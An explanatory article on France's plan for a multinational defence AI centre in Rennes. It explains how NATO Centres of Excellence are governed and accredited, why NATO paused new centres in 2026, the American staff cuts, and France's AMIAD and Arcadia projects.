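# France's plan for a NATO artificial intelligence centre in Rennes

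## What is a NATO Centre of Excellence?

A NATO Centre of Excellence is a body that a group of states runs and pays for, and that NATO accredits, or formally recognises, as a source of expertise, training and doctrine on one subject. France first proposed the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) as one of these centres. The multinational centre is planned to open in Rennes, in Brittany, in 2027. It aims to speed up the use of artificial intelligence to support military operations, according to the news agency report in onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026). By mid-November 2026, NATO had paused the creation of new centres. France is now founding the centre outside the alliance but still wants NATO's recognition, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026).

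### What the centres do

NATO's web page *Centres of Excellence*, updated in May 2026, lists 30 accredited centres. Each specialises in one field. Estonia hosts the centre for cyber defence, Hungary the one for military medicine, and Norway the one for cold weather operations. France already hosts two, for air operations near Lyon and for space in Toulouse. The total of 30 slightly overstates the network's present strength, because the United States has withdrawn from leading the centre for naval operations in Norfolk, Virginia. NATO Allied Command Transformation expected that centre to become unable to operate in mid-2026 and to close formally in late 2027.

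Allied Command Transformation, also in Norfolk, assesses and coordinates the centres. It dates from the reorganisation that followed the alliance's 2002 Prague summit, when NATO gave one of its two top commands the job of modernising allied forces instead of directing operations. The idea of accredited centres came out of the same reform. NATO's Military Committee, made up of the allies' senior military representatives, adopted a concept for them in December 2003, and the first centre, for air power, was accredited in 2005.

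NATO sorts the centres' work into four "pillars". Education and training covers courses and support for exercises. Analysis and lessons learned involves collecting observations from operations and exercises and working out what forces should change. Doctrine development means drafting and revising common standards and the principles by which allied forces agree to operate. Concept development and experimentation involves trying out new ideas before NATO turns them into requirements. Much of this work is meant to improve interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange data and work together.

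NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) credits the network with more than 150 NATO-approved courses, nearly 20,000 people trained a year and over 300 projects. The centres are also custodians of 42 allied publications, which they keep up to date. These figures come from the body that promotes the centres. They are evidence that the network is busy, but they don't measure how much any army changed because of it.

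### Why they stand outside the command structure

Centres of Excellence are not part of the NATO command structure, the chain of permanent headquarters under the alliance's two supreme commanders. The reason given in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026) is that this gives the alliance access to specialised national knowledge without creating new commands or duplicating what it already has. The first principle in the command's catalogue is "No cost to NATO", and the original concept also ruled out staffing the centres at the expense of posts in the command structure.

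Under this arrangement, NATO cannot give a centre orders. It can expect an accredited centre to put NATO's requests first and to advise the command structure in the centre's field, but only within the centre's means and with the approval of the states that fund it. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the centres as having one foot inside the alliance and one foot outside.

Frédéric Tuset-Anres, then a legal adviser at the command, argued in an article in NATO Legal Gazette's *NATO Legal Cornerstones* (2014), written in his own name, that the centres were not subsidiary bodies of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political authority, although some people had said they were. The Council neither sets the centres up nor empowers them to act on its behalf, and their decisions do not bind NATO unless a NATO authority endorses them. Until then, a centre's studies must carry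 a disclaimer that they do not express NATO policy. A paper on military AI from an accredited centre would therefore be only the view of its authors or of the centre until a NATO authority endorsed it.

### Who pays, who votes and who sets the work

States take part in three roles. The framework nation proposes and hosts the centre, provides the premises and usually contributes the largest share of the staff and funding. Sponsoring nations are the allies that sign the founding agreement, send staff and pay a share of the costs. Countries outside NATO can join as contributing partners, with access to the centre's products but no vote. Membership varies widely between centres. Almost every ally belongs to the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, along with partners such as Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, while France is the only member of the air operations centre near Lyon.

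The centres can almost never draw on common funding, the pool of money to which all allies contribute. Under the Military Committee's 2020 policy, the sponsoring nations pay for infrastructure, operation and maintenance, though NATO's resource authorities may allow an exception. In January 2014, as NATO Legal Gazette recorded, the Military Committee considered reimbursing centres for work they did for NATO. It concluded that this would mean revising the whole concept, and that the allies had shown no strong need for that.

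The centre for strategic communications in Riga shows how participants split a centre's costs. Seven defence ministries founded it in July 2014 through the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Each participant pays a share of the running costs equal to its share of the posts, including any it leaves empty. Of the 20 posts at the start, Latvia held 13 and so took on 65% of the shared costs. Germany held two, or 10%, and Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom held one each, or 5%.

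The Riga centre's founders set a small contribution for 2015, capped at €25,000 per post, on top of the salary and allowances that each state pays its own people. Latvia covered all first-year costs and provided the building, furniture, heating and initial computer equipment free of charge. For the smaller members of a centre like this, the main contribution was a qualified officer. An AI centre that needed a lot of computing power would presumably cost more.

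NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is a NATO Centre of Excellence?* (2025) describes a steering committee on which every sponsoring nation has a representative. At the centre in Riga, each participant has one vote regardless of how much money it contributes, and a single "no" defeats a proposal, although an abstention does not. Latvia, the framework nation, appoints the director and supplies the committee's chair, but neither votes. A framework nation therefore has influence through the staff, premises and daily management, but it cannot outvote a partner that sends one officer.

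The steering committee also approves the annual work programme. NATO headquarters and commands submit requests for support through an online tool, normally before June for work in the following year. The centre checks whether it has the expertise and staff, and Allied Command Transformation ranks competing requests. The committee then accepts or rejects these requests and those from member states. At the Riga centre, requests that Allied Command Transformation passes on for NATO have first priority, but the committee can still refuse them. NATO normally pays nothing for the result.

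### From offer to accreditation

Accreditation follows a set procedure, which NATO describes as follows:

1. The framework nation formally offers the centre to the chair of the Military Committee. It may be answering a need that the committee has identified, or acting on its own initiative.
2. The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, who heads Allied Command Transformation, gives advice after coordinating with the supreme commander in Europe. The Military Committee may then accept the offer and tell the command to proceed.
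3. The framework nation develops the concept, drafts an "operational" memorandum of understanding and presents the project to other states. Those that want to join negotiate the text, which settles staff, costs and governance.
4. The framework and sponsoring nations negotiate a "functional" memorandum with Allied Command Transformation, which governs the centre's relationship with NATO.
5. Allied Command Transformation adapts the Military Committee's general criteria to the centre in question. The framework nation requests accreditation, and a team from the command visits and assesses the centre.
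6. The Military Committee and then the North Atlantic Council approve the accreditation.

The criteria are either mandatory or highly desirable. A centre has to show expertise across the four pillars, conform to NATO's procedures and standards, and open its activities to all allies. It must also offer something that NATO does not already have. This is probably the hardest criterion to define for a centre on artificial intelligence, because AI is relevant to the subjects of most existing centres. The Riga centre, for example, already runs a course on AI for communicators. Accreditation is not permanent, and Allied Command Transformation reassesses the centres periodically. It carried out eleven such assessments in 2025.

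The rules are being revised. In 2025 the command led a review that merged the policy and the criteria into one document. When it published its catalogue that December, the allies had not yet fully agreed on the new version, and the older texts remained in force.

The centre in Riga was accredited about a year and a half after Latvia's offer. Latvia's chief of defence sent the offer to the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation in Norfolk on 20 February 2013, and the commander replied on 26 April. The seven ministries signed the memorandum on 1 July 2014, and the centre's accreditation dates from 1 September 2014. Under the 2020 policy, the offer goes to the Military Committee, so the allies now make a collective decision near the start of the process as well as at the end.

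NATO decides by consensus, without voting, at every level from the North Atlantic Council down through its committees. Consultations continue until a decision is acceptable to all allies. One ally can therefore hold up a centre when the Military Committee considers the offer, when it considers accreditation, and finally in the Council, even if that ally has no plan to join the centre or pay for it.

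The operational memorandum, however, needs the consent only of the states that sign it. A framework nation that finds partners can therefore found a centre with them, staff it and start work without asking the rest of the alliance. They cannot call the centre NATO-accredited, because the 2020 policy reserves that title for centres with the Council's approval.

Accreditation does not automatically settle a centre's legal status. The Council may also "activate" an accredited centre as a NATO military body and grant it international status under the Paris Protocol, the 1952 treaty on the alliance's military headquarters. NATO Legal Gazette lists the conditions, which Tuset-Anres derived from older Council rules. NATO members must have founded the centre in that capacity, and at least two of them must sponsor it. The centre must be available to the alliance, meet the accreditation criteria and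 have a military organisation, though it may employ civilians. A centre with one member, like the one near Lyon, can therefore be accredited without qualifying for international status.

In practice, international status affects staff and liability. Before the Riga centre had this status, foreign officers posted there came under national law and the general agreement on allied forces stationed in one another's countries. The Paris Protocol now governs claims arising from the centre's activities, and Latvia promised to seek a supplementary agreement with Allied Command Transformation on the staff's position.

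### The ladder of commitment

Governments can support a planned centre with different levels of commitment. The weakest form is reported backing, which does not bind a government to anything. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (October 2026) reported that London, Berlin and Rome supported the project for Rennes. Such backing may mean that a defence ministry intends to send staff, or only that its representatives will not object when the matter comes before the Military Committee. Because decisions require consensus, a government also helps by not objecting, but this does not fund any posts.

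A declared intention to join is firmer. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared theirs together with France at a founding conference in Rennes on 20 November 2026, onvista reported, citing an announcement by the French defence ministry. The United Kingdom was not among them. Going back on a public declaration is politically damaging for a government, but the declaration does not by itself commit it to a number of officers or a sum of money. Under NATO's procedure, states that have expressed an interest must still negotiate the memorandum. A week before the conference, neither the funding nor the membership of the Rennes centre was final, according to EconoTimes.

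A signed memorandum makes the commitments specific. Each state that signed the Riga memorandum took on at least one post, a share of the budget and a seat on the steering committee. But the Latvian Ministry of Defence and its partners wrote that they did not intend to create rights or obligations under international law. They settle disputes only by consultation, and contributions depend on each country's normal budget approval. Germany signed on the understanding that it would send nobody before January 2015.

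A participant can leave by giving twelve months' written notice and paying its share until the end of the financial year in which the notice expires. A participant that fails to provide staff or money for more than a year loses its vote, and after more than two years the others treat it as having withdrawn. The agreement ends if the framework nation, which hosts the centre, leaves.

Accreditation, the highest level, adds little to the member states' obligations. Most of its requirements apply to the centre, which must give priority to NATO's requests and be reassessed. Allies that did not join the memorandum take on no costs by approving accreditation.

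For Rennes, the last two steps may be hard to separate. The Riga memorandum takes effect for a state only if that state also signs the functional memorandum with Allied Command Transformation, and it ends if the functional memorandum ends. If founders copied that model while NATO was not taking on new centres, their agreement could not enter into force. France and its partners will need a text that can take effect without NATO's signature and allows NATO to sign later.

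## How did the plan for Rennes change during 2026?

Until the autumn of 2026, France planned the Rennes centre as an ordinary NATO Centre of Excellence. NATO did not approve it by an early target date, and the alliance's pause on new centres made later approval unlikely. In November France announced that it would found the centre outside the alliance. The site and the planned 2027 opening did not change.

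### May: approval expected within days

In late May, Defence24's *NATO chooses France for AI* cited a report by La Lettre, a French newsletter on politics and business, that Rennes would host NATO's AI centre. La Lettre reported that the centre would have about 50 staff and that NATO's members would give their formal approval in early June.

The headline overstated the news. NATO had not yet approved anything, and Defence24, a Polish defence news site, did not say who had selected Rennes. Under NATO's procedure, the state that offers a centre also proposes its location, so France alone may have chosen Rennes.

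It is also unclear which approval La Lettre meant. Accreditation in June was hardly possible, because it requires a signed memorandum and in November no state had yet formally committed to Rennes. The June decision was more likely the Military Committee's acceptance of France's offer.

The original June date passed without NATO's approval. On 22 October, La Lettre still described that approval as a condition for opening the centre. It also mentioned early resistance from the United States, which may explain the delay.

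### October: backing from three capitals

The October report named London, Berlin and Rome as supporters. La Lettre said they had been won over by General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, and Bertrand Rondepierre, head of AMIAD, the French defence ministry's artificial intelligence agency. It still expected the centre to open in 2027, provided NATO approved it by Christmas.

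Carcy's part in this suggests that the Military Committee, where he represents France, had still not accepted the offer. Support from three large allies would have helped there, but it did not guarantee a consensus. France was also asking for a new centre at an awkward time. La Lettre reported that NATO was cutting back its centres, and that the command and control centre in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, was set to close.

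This account of other governments' views came from one newsletter, which credited French officials with the success. It is better evidence that the three governments would not object than that any of them had decided to send staff or money.

### 12 November: France goes ahead without NATO

The French defence ministry announced ICAID on 12 November. This was firmer evidence of the project than the earlier reports, because it came publicly from the ministry itself. According to EconoTimes, the ministry's notice for that day's briefing named Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, AMIAD's deputy director, as the speaker. Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026) reported that evening that the centre aimed to gain NATO recognition, according to the ministry.

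The next day, Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reported in more detail that France was going ahead without waiting for NATO to lift its freeze on new centres, but still wanted accreditation in the long run.

The start date of the freeze is uncertain. EconoTimes, which drew on reports by Reuters and Euronews, said that NATO had paused the creation of new centres while it reviewed its policy, but gave no date. NATO may have decided on the pause in the three weeks after La Lettre's October report, or the pause may already have been in force and the French side may have expected it to end by Christmas.

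Outside the NATO framework, France could negotiate with partners and open the centre without every ally's consent. This is probably why the opening date stayed the same even though the approval did not come. Le Monde Informatique and Reuters (as summarised by EconoTimes) both gave summer 2027 as the target.

Under the announced plan, the centre should have at least 34 civilian and military staff, 17 of them French, Le Monde Informatique reported. La Lettre had reported about 50 in May, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Thirty-four is a minimum, and 50 may have been the size that France hoped to reach with more members.

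At the minimum size, France would fill half the posts and its partners would have to fill the other 17. Latvia filled a larger share, 65%, at the strategic communications centre in Riga, and most of its partners took on only one post each. France therefore needs either many more members than Latvia had or members willing to send several people each.

The funding was not settled either. If the founders divided the running costs by posts, as the Riga members do, France would pay half at the minimum size. But they do not have to copy that rule, and France could offer to pay more to attract partners.

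By 13 November, six allied countries had expressed interest in becoming members, but none had officially committed. Le Monde Informatique did not name them.

### 19 and 20 November: the conference in Rennes

A week later the ministry held the centre's first founding conference. It overlapped with the last day of European Cyber Week, an event that brings military and industry specialists to Rennes. Le Monde Informatique reported beforehand that representatives of 22 nations were expected to work out how the centre would operate and how its members would govern it. The later news agency reports do not say how many came.

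*La France lance un centre international de l'IA de défense à Rennes* (Boero, 2026) had given 20 November as the date of the official launch, but in legal terms the event fell short of one. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden "officially announced their intention to join", according to the ministry's statement, which the Turkish agency Anadolu quoted in The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The headline describes the four countries as joining, but the quoted statement reports only their intention to do so. The ministry described drafting the founding texts as the next step, so there was not yet an agreement to sign.

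Still, the declarations were progress. By 13 November six unnamed allies had expressed interest to France, and a week later four governments had let the ministry name them as future members. If all four were among the original six, at least two interested allies had not yet declared themselves.

Germany and Italy are on both the November list and the one in La Lettre's October report. The November list adds Poland and Sweden and omits the United Kingdom. Poland had its own interest in hosting such a centre.

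Britain is not on the ministry's list of countries that declared an intention to join, but the list does not show whether it refused. In October the question was whether to support a NATO centre, and in November it was whether to join a centre that NATO had not approved. The British government may support the project but want to see the founding texts first or wait until NATO recognises the centre. It may also have lost interest when the project left the NATO framework.

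All five declared participants belong to the European Union, as onvista pointed out, but the ministry did not present the centre as an EU project. It said the initiative remained open to other "like-minded nations", which could include countries outside both the EU and NATO. The founders of ICAID can give such countries a vote, but NATO's rules do not allow that in an accredited centre, so the founders might have to change their rules again to gain accreditation.

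### The timetable for 2027

The participating states are to draft the founding texts and then meet in March 2027 to formalise their commitments, according to Le Monde Informatique, and the centre is due to open that summer. The ministry's statement after the conference was less specific. It set the goal of "full operational capability in the course of 2027", as The Express Tribune reported, which gives the ministry until the end of the year. The two targets are compatible because a centre can open with a small staff well before it reaches full capability.

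This is a fast schedule. Latvia took more than 16 months to go from its offer to a signed memorandum for the Riga centre, while the March meeting comes about four months after the Rennes conference. But France had been working on the project since at least May, and it does not have to negotiate with NATO at the same time. The states still have to agree on posts, costs and voting rights. If they only confirm in March that they will take part, and sign later, it would be hard to open the centre in summer without a mostly French staff.

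The November reports give no target date for NATO to recognise the centre. Recognition depends on when the alliance ends its pause and what its new policy requires.

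## Why did NATO pause new centres, and what was the American objection?

NATO paused new centres while it reviewed its policy on them, according to press reports from 12 and 13 November 2026. The alliance does not appear to have explained the pause publicly, so any account of its reasons is partly inference. Even less is public about the American objection to Rennes, which La Lettre mentioned only briefly in October.

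### When did the pause begin, and who decided it?

The start date of the pause and the body that decided on it are not public. Le Monde Informatique attributed the pause to "the Alliance", and EconoTimes, relaying a Euronews report, attributed it to NATO.

The pause probably began in 2026. NATO Allied Command Transformation's 2026 catalogue still described the number of centres as growing. The command and other NATO staffs had also listed subjects for possible future centres, to guide allies that might want to found one. That list would have been of little use if NATO had already stopped taking new centres, although a promotional catalogue can carry over old wording. In late May 2026, La Lettre still expected NATO to approve the Rennes centre within days. If the pause had already begun, few people outside NATO can have known about it.

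The decision most likely came from the Military Committee or the North Atlantic Council, which must both approve a new centre. Both work by consensus, so if the pause was formal, France must have accepted it or at least chosen not to block it. But the pause could also have happened without a formal decision, because one government can hold up every candidate by refusing to consider new offers until the allies have revised the policy.

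### What does the policy review cover?

The review Euronews mentioned is probably the one that Allied Command Transformation led in 2025 at the Military Committee's direction. The policy under review covers how centres are defined and accredited, their relations with NATO and their legal arrangements. The command has publicly described only one change, merging the policy with the accreditation criteria. It has not said whether the new text would limit the number of centres or make accreditation harder.

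The review has no public end date. According to the command's catalogue, the new text would remain a draft "until further notice" with the International Military Staff, the Military Committee's executive staff. Both the committee and the Council still had to approve it.

NATO could in principle have assessed Rennes under the older rules while the review was unfinished. The allies may have wanted new centres to meet the new rules from the start, or some of them may have wanted fewer centres. The catalogue's foreword contains some signs of the second motive. In it, Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads Allied Command Transformation, announced "a renewed focus on rationalizing resources" and urged the centres to share their work and avoid duplication. However, he did not call for closures or a halt to new centres.

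### The closures in Utrecht and Norfolk

In October, La Lettre reported that NATO was cutting back its centres and gave one example, the planned closure of the command and control centre in Utrecht. Command and control is how commanders direct and monitor their forces. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Orchestrating Transformation* (2025) describes the Utrecht centre as the only NATO-accredited organisation devoted solely to this subject. If that is right, its closure would not remove a duplicate.

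Neither the Dutch government nor NATO appears to have given a public reason for the closure. One possible reason is that the centre has few members. According to the centre itself (NATO C2COE, 2026), its only sponsoring nations were the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United States when its steering board met on 9 April 2026, and all three attended. If the United States left, the Dutch would have only one partner to share the costs with. But the United States was still a member in April, and there are no reports that it plans to leave.

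The centre remained active after that meeting. In September it hosted the team that writes AJP-01, the alliance's most general statement of joint doctrine. It was also testing a wargame about command and control for NATO's operational command, and during the year it advertised for a financial manager. The news on NATO C2COE's website up to early autumn included no closure notice. La Lettre's report may still be correct, since a centre can keep working for a long time after its host decides to close it.

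The naval operations centre in Norfolk is expected to close for a clearer reason. The United States is giving up the lead, and the centre is unlikely to stay open unless another state takes over.

These two cases do not show that NATO has adopted a plan to shrink the network. The alliance does not own the centres and cannot order a host to keep paying for one. As recently as May 2026, all 30 accredited centres presented their work at NATO headquarters, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO event highlights Centres of Excellence shaping military innovation* (2026). Their directors also met NATO's leadership there.

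### American staff cuts

The United States has been reducing its part in the centres since at least January 2026. That month, *Pentagon moves to cut U.S. participation in some NATO advisory groups* (2026), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the Pentagon planned to remove about 200 military personnel from NATO bodies, mostly from the Centres of Excellence. It would not replace people when their postings ended, so the process could take years. The officials who described the plan said that the Pentagon had been considering it for months and that American participation in the centres would not end altogether.

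Reuters's sources also put the cut at about 200 posts, roughly half of the 400 that Americans held in the affected bodies (*US to cut roughly 200 NATO positions, sources say*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2026). But Reuters named only an intelligence centre in Britain, the special operations command in Brussels and a naval headquarters in Portugal, none of which is an accredited Centre of Excellence. It could not obtain a full list, so it is unclear how many of the 200 posts were in Centres of Excellence.

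The sources did not tell Reuters why the United States was making the cuts, but the agency noted that the cuts fitted the Trump administration's stated aim of moving resources towards the Western Hemisphere. In 2025 the administration had withdrawn a brigade from Romania, cut security aid to the Baltic states and pressed European allies to take charge of the continent's defence. A NATO official said that changes in American staffing were not unusual and that the American presence in Europe was larger than it had been in years. The 200 posts are about 0.25% of the roughly 80,000 American military personnel in Europe, but specialists are hard to replace. Lauren Speranza, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, told the Post that withdrawing them would cause "a bit of a brain drain".

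By June the United States was leaving a dozen or so centres, including the one for defence against terrorism in Ankara and the one for energy security in Vilnius, according to Defence24's *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO*. The original plan, according to the same commentary, had covered all the centres. The commentary, written by someone who had taken part in exercises at several of them, argued strongly for keeping the Americans there and gave no source for the figure of a dozen. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list that would confirm the total or the two named withdrawals.

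A broader review of American forces in Europe was under way at the same time. It was due to produce at least four sets of options for the defence secretary by 6 November and finish in December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. France announced six days after the first deadline that it would go ahead without NATO. No report connects the two events, and the review concerns American forces rather than the centres affected by the pause, which any ally might found.

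### What did the United States object to in Rennes?

The only evidence for an American objection to Rennes is a phrase in La Lettre's summary of its October article, which described the centre as on course to open in 2027 "despite early US resistance". The summary does not name the officials who resisted or say whether they opposed the centre's subject, its location, its French leadership or the creation of any new centre. No American official appears to have stated an objection publicly.

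The word "early" suggests that the resistance had weakened by October. La Lettre still thought NATO might approve the centre by Christmas, which would have been impossible if the United States had firmly refused. The objection is therefore less likely to have led directly to the pause, though the United States may have dropped its opposition to Rennes itself and still wanted the policy settled first.

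The objection may have been part of the general American retreat from the centres, since a government leaving a dozen of them might see no need for another. But the staff cuts do not explain why Washington would try to stop others from founding one. The United States would not have had to join the Rennes centre, send anyone there or help pay for it, and a centre run and funded by Europeans would even suit its demand that they do more for their own defence.

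A commercial motive is also conceivable. EconoTimes noted that European forces get much of their AI-enabled military software from American companies such as Palantir. A French-led centre that helped set common standards could affect those suppliers, but no source reports that the United States raised this point.

### Does NATO have too many centres?

The main argument for keeping the centres is that they give NATO specialist knowledge at little cost to its common budget. The states that set up a centre pay for it because they care about its subject, and other states can use its courses and publications. Allied Command Transformation also values the centres' position outside the chain of command, which lets them work flexibly and try out ideas alongside the formal commands. The centre for naval mine warfare, for example, supports experiments with uncrewed systems at multinational exercises.

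The Defence24 commentary gives a more striking example, from exercises its author joined in 2021 with Ukrainian officers and decision-makers. The exercises covered Russian attacks on energy infrastructure and disruption to supplies. The author estimates that events after the 2022 invasion bore out more than 80% of the scenarios, but the commentary does not explain how this figure was calculated or name the centre that organised the exercises. The example supports planning with partners, but it is weak evidence for the value of 30 separate institutions.

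The centres also take up NATO staff time, despite the principle of "No cost to NATO". Allied Command Transformation assigns an officer or civilian expert to each centre, handles requests for its work and periodically sends a team to assess it, so each additional centre means more work. Closing a centre would save NATO some of that work, but most of the savings would go to the states that had been funding the centre.

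People are probably the scarcest resource for those states. A small country that fills one post in each of ten centres has ten specialists abroad whom it may need at home. As more centres open, they compete for the same officers, and some posts are likely to stay empty. The American cuts make this worse, because the United States leaves posts vacant as its officers go home, and other allies can fill them only by sending more of their own people.

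The argument about overlap applies most directly to Rennes. In *Poland should fight to become a host nation for NATO AI Centre*, Karolina Grenda of the SET Foundation told Olech that the mandate France wanted largely overlapped with the work of the existing centres for command and cyber defence. She thought this risked making responsibilities unclear in a network that already had 30 centres. She still wanted NATO to have an AI centre, but in Poland and with a mandate limited to AI as a technology, because the existing centres each dealt with only one use of it. Closing the Utrecht centre would remove part of the overlap she described and leave the alliance without a centre for AI in command.

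## Why did both France and Poland want to host the centre?

France wanted to host the centre because it already had a military AI agency near Rennes and hoped to influence how its allies use the technology. In Poland, a group of think tanks proposed hosting the centre, arguing that the country's role on NATO's eastern flank made it a natural host. The Polish government does not appear to have made a formal bid. In November 2026 it declared that it intended to join the French-led centre instead.

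### AMIAD, the French agency behind the project

The French defence ministry decided to invest in AI in 2018 and presented a strategy the following year. In May 2024 it launched an agency called AMIAD so that France could control its own military AI instead of depending on other powers, according to the French technology site ActuIA. The agency's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, had been a rapporteur on the government's review of AI policy led by the mathematician Cédric Villani.

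ActuIA reported that AMIAD had about 100 staff and a budget of €300 million, without saying what period the budget covered. These figures are probably out of date, since they date from the opening of the agency's research branch, when Sébastien Lecornu was still armed forces minister. The agency planned to triple its staff by 2026. If it did, it now has about 300 people, nearly nine times the minimum of 34 planned for ICAID, and could fill the 17 French posts with its own staff.

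AMIAD has two sites. Its technical branch is in Bruz, a town near Rennes. Its research branch is in Palaiseau, south of Paris, on the campus of the École Polytechnique, an engineering school with military status. The research branch is meant to work with universities and companies and to interest young researchers in defence.

The agency has also contracted to buy a supercomputer through a partnership with HP and Orange, which ActuIA described as Europe's most powerful classified computer for military AI. Engineers can use a classified machine to train and run models on secret data that they could not send to an ordinary commercial data centre. The supercomputer could be a strong argument for France as host, because a multinational AI centre will need computing power. But France does not appear to have promised foreign officers access to it, and states usually restrict access to their secret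 systems.

AMIAD's early projects included new jamming systems and GenIAl.intradef, a secure generative AI service for the ministry's staff. Lecornu also gave it a programme for autonomous robots that operate in groups. Its current projects include a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to Le Fil IA's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026), an automatically written summary of an interview with the agency's technical deputy director, Alain Droniou.

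The agency signed a memorandum of understanding with the French AI company Mistral at the opening in Palaiseau. It covers joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text. It also covers turning some of Mistral's technology into products for the armed forces. The agreement gives AMIAD a French source of advanced models in an industry that American companies dominate.

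### Why Rennes?

Bruz was already a military technology site before AMIAD arrived. The French defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), has its information technology centre there. ActuIA described this centre as a technical expert for the ministry, particularly on cybersecurity. An army equipment maintenance regiment is also based in the town.

Rennes also hosts European Cyber Week, during which AMIAD runs a conference on AI for defence. Defence24 gave these reasons in May for calling the choice of city "not random", and described Rennes as one of France's most important centres of cyber defence.

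A new centre with a few dozen staff could borrow specialists from these neighbours for short projects or ask DGA engineers how they test systems, and it would meet companies at an event that already draws them to the city. A centre elsewhere would need several years to build these contacts.

The disadvantage is that almost all of these neighbours are French public bodies, and AMIAD also leads the project. If the centre relies on them for data, computers and expertise, its foreign members may find it hard to tell its work apart from the French ministry's.

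### What does France hope to gain?

One aim is influence over shared doctrine. Defence24, a Polish outlet, argued that hosting the centre would give Paris influence over how NATO thinks about AI in command, intelligence, cyber defence and targeting. This is the outlet's interpretation of French policy, not a French statement, but it fits how the centres work. Other governments can amend or reject a centre's draft of a common publication, but they usually start from that draft. The state that hosts the drafters and supplies half of them has a good chance to shape it.

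Being first would have added to this influence. A new centre has to offer something that NATO lacks, and none of the 30 accredited centres has AI as its main subject. Once NATO had accredited a general AI centre in Rennes or in Poland, other countries would have struggled to justify a second one.

ICAID will have less of this influence outside NATO. It can still write guidance, but no NATO authority has to consider it. Its early influence will depend on whether its members' armed forces adopt its work. Germany, Italy and Poland have some of the largest forces in the European Union, so common practice among the five declared participants would still matter to the rest of the alliance. The loss of direct access to NATO doctrine may also explain why France continues to seek recognition.

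The other aim is to rely less on American suppliers. France's chief of the defence staff said control of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could not leave it to China or the United States, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron devoted a meeting of his defence council to AI on 14 October, as Loupia reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (2026).

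Some analysts outside France share this concern. In a November brief, *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Estonia, argued that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States. It was particularly concerned about access to advanced models, which it thought armed forces would need to coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It also found that European countries were adopting military AI at very different rates, and called for national and collective efforts.

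The main competitor is the American company Palantir, whose Maven system combines battlefield data and helps commanders plan operations. Some European officials say no European product yet matches Palantir's scale, number of users or operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

ICAID could make it easier for European companies to compete, although it would not close that gap by itself, since a small body of experts cannot replace a large software company. Armies tend to trust a system that others have already used in operations, which favours Palantir. Common tests would give companies another way to show that a newer product works, and shared data formats would make it cheaper for an army to change supplier. But fair tests might show that the American product was better, and common formats would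 help every company that adopted them, including Palantir.

### Arcadia and the refusal in Brussels

France's alternative to Maven is Arcadia, a command system that uses AI to combine data from sources such as satellites, radars, drones and soldiers into a single picture for commanders. France tested it in June 2026 at a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland, according to The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026), which listed Mistral, Safran, Thales and Airbus among Arcadia's developers. Lausson wrote in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026) that the system will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027. ICAID is therefore due to open before Arcadia is in use.

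In July the project seemed to have strong European support. According to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military AI software* (Stanciuc, 2026), Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration that named Arcadia as a starting point for a sovereign European "digital backbone" for defence.

German officials were less enthusiastic in private. In internal government notes, which Politico saw and Stanciuc described in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (2026), they warned that Germany might replace its dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. They wrote that work with Arcadia must not undermine Germany's efforts to build its own data platform. They also accepted that Germany would have to exchange information with the French system whatever it built itself.

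The European Union then declined to fund Arcadia as a "project of common interest", a label for defence projects that several member states pursue together. Stanciuc reported the refusal on 7 September, though it is usually dated to October because La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) appeared that month. On 28 September the member states adopted the first list of such projects, as announced in the Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026). The five projects cover drones, maritime and seabed security, space, air and missile defence, and surveillance of the eastern flank.

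According to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026), the successful bids each brought together about ten manufacturers from several countries, while Arcadia was judged too exclusively French ("trop franco-français") "for the time being". La Lettre's summary did not name the EU scheme. The decision may be the refusal that Stanciuc had reported, or it may concern a separate application for other EU money.

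If it was the same scheme, France lost little money. The five chosen projects share €325 million from the EU's defence industry programme, according to Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026). That is an average of €65 million each, while La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) reported that Arcadia would cost billions of euros. The loss of partners probably mattered more, because a command system becomes more useful as more allies connect to it. Each of the five projects has between 17 and 28 participants.

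### Does the setback make partners in Rennes more valuable?

The refusal probably made partners in Rennes somewhat more valuable to France, but it cannot explain why France wanted the centre. France was already seeking NATO's approval in May, months before anyone reported the refusal. No French official appears to have publicly linked the two projects.

The centre has a fairly clear political benefit for France, which can now cite it as evidence that it can work with other countries on military AI. Brussels had just found a major French military AI project too French, but five weeks after La Lettre's article, four other governments declared that they would join the Rennes centre. Officers from partner countries would also get to know French systems and their developers, and might later recommend the systems at home.

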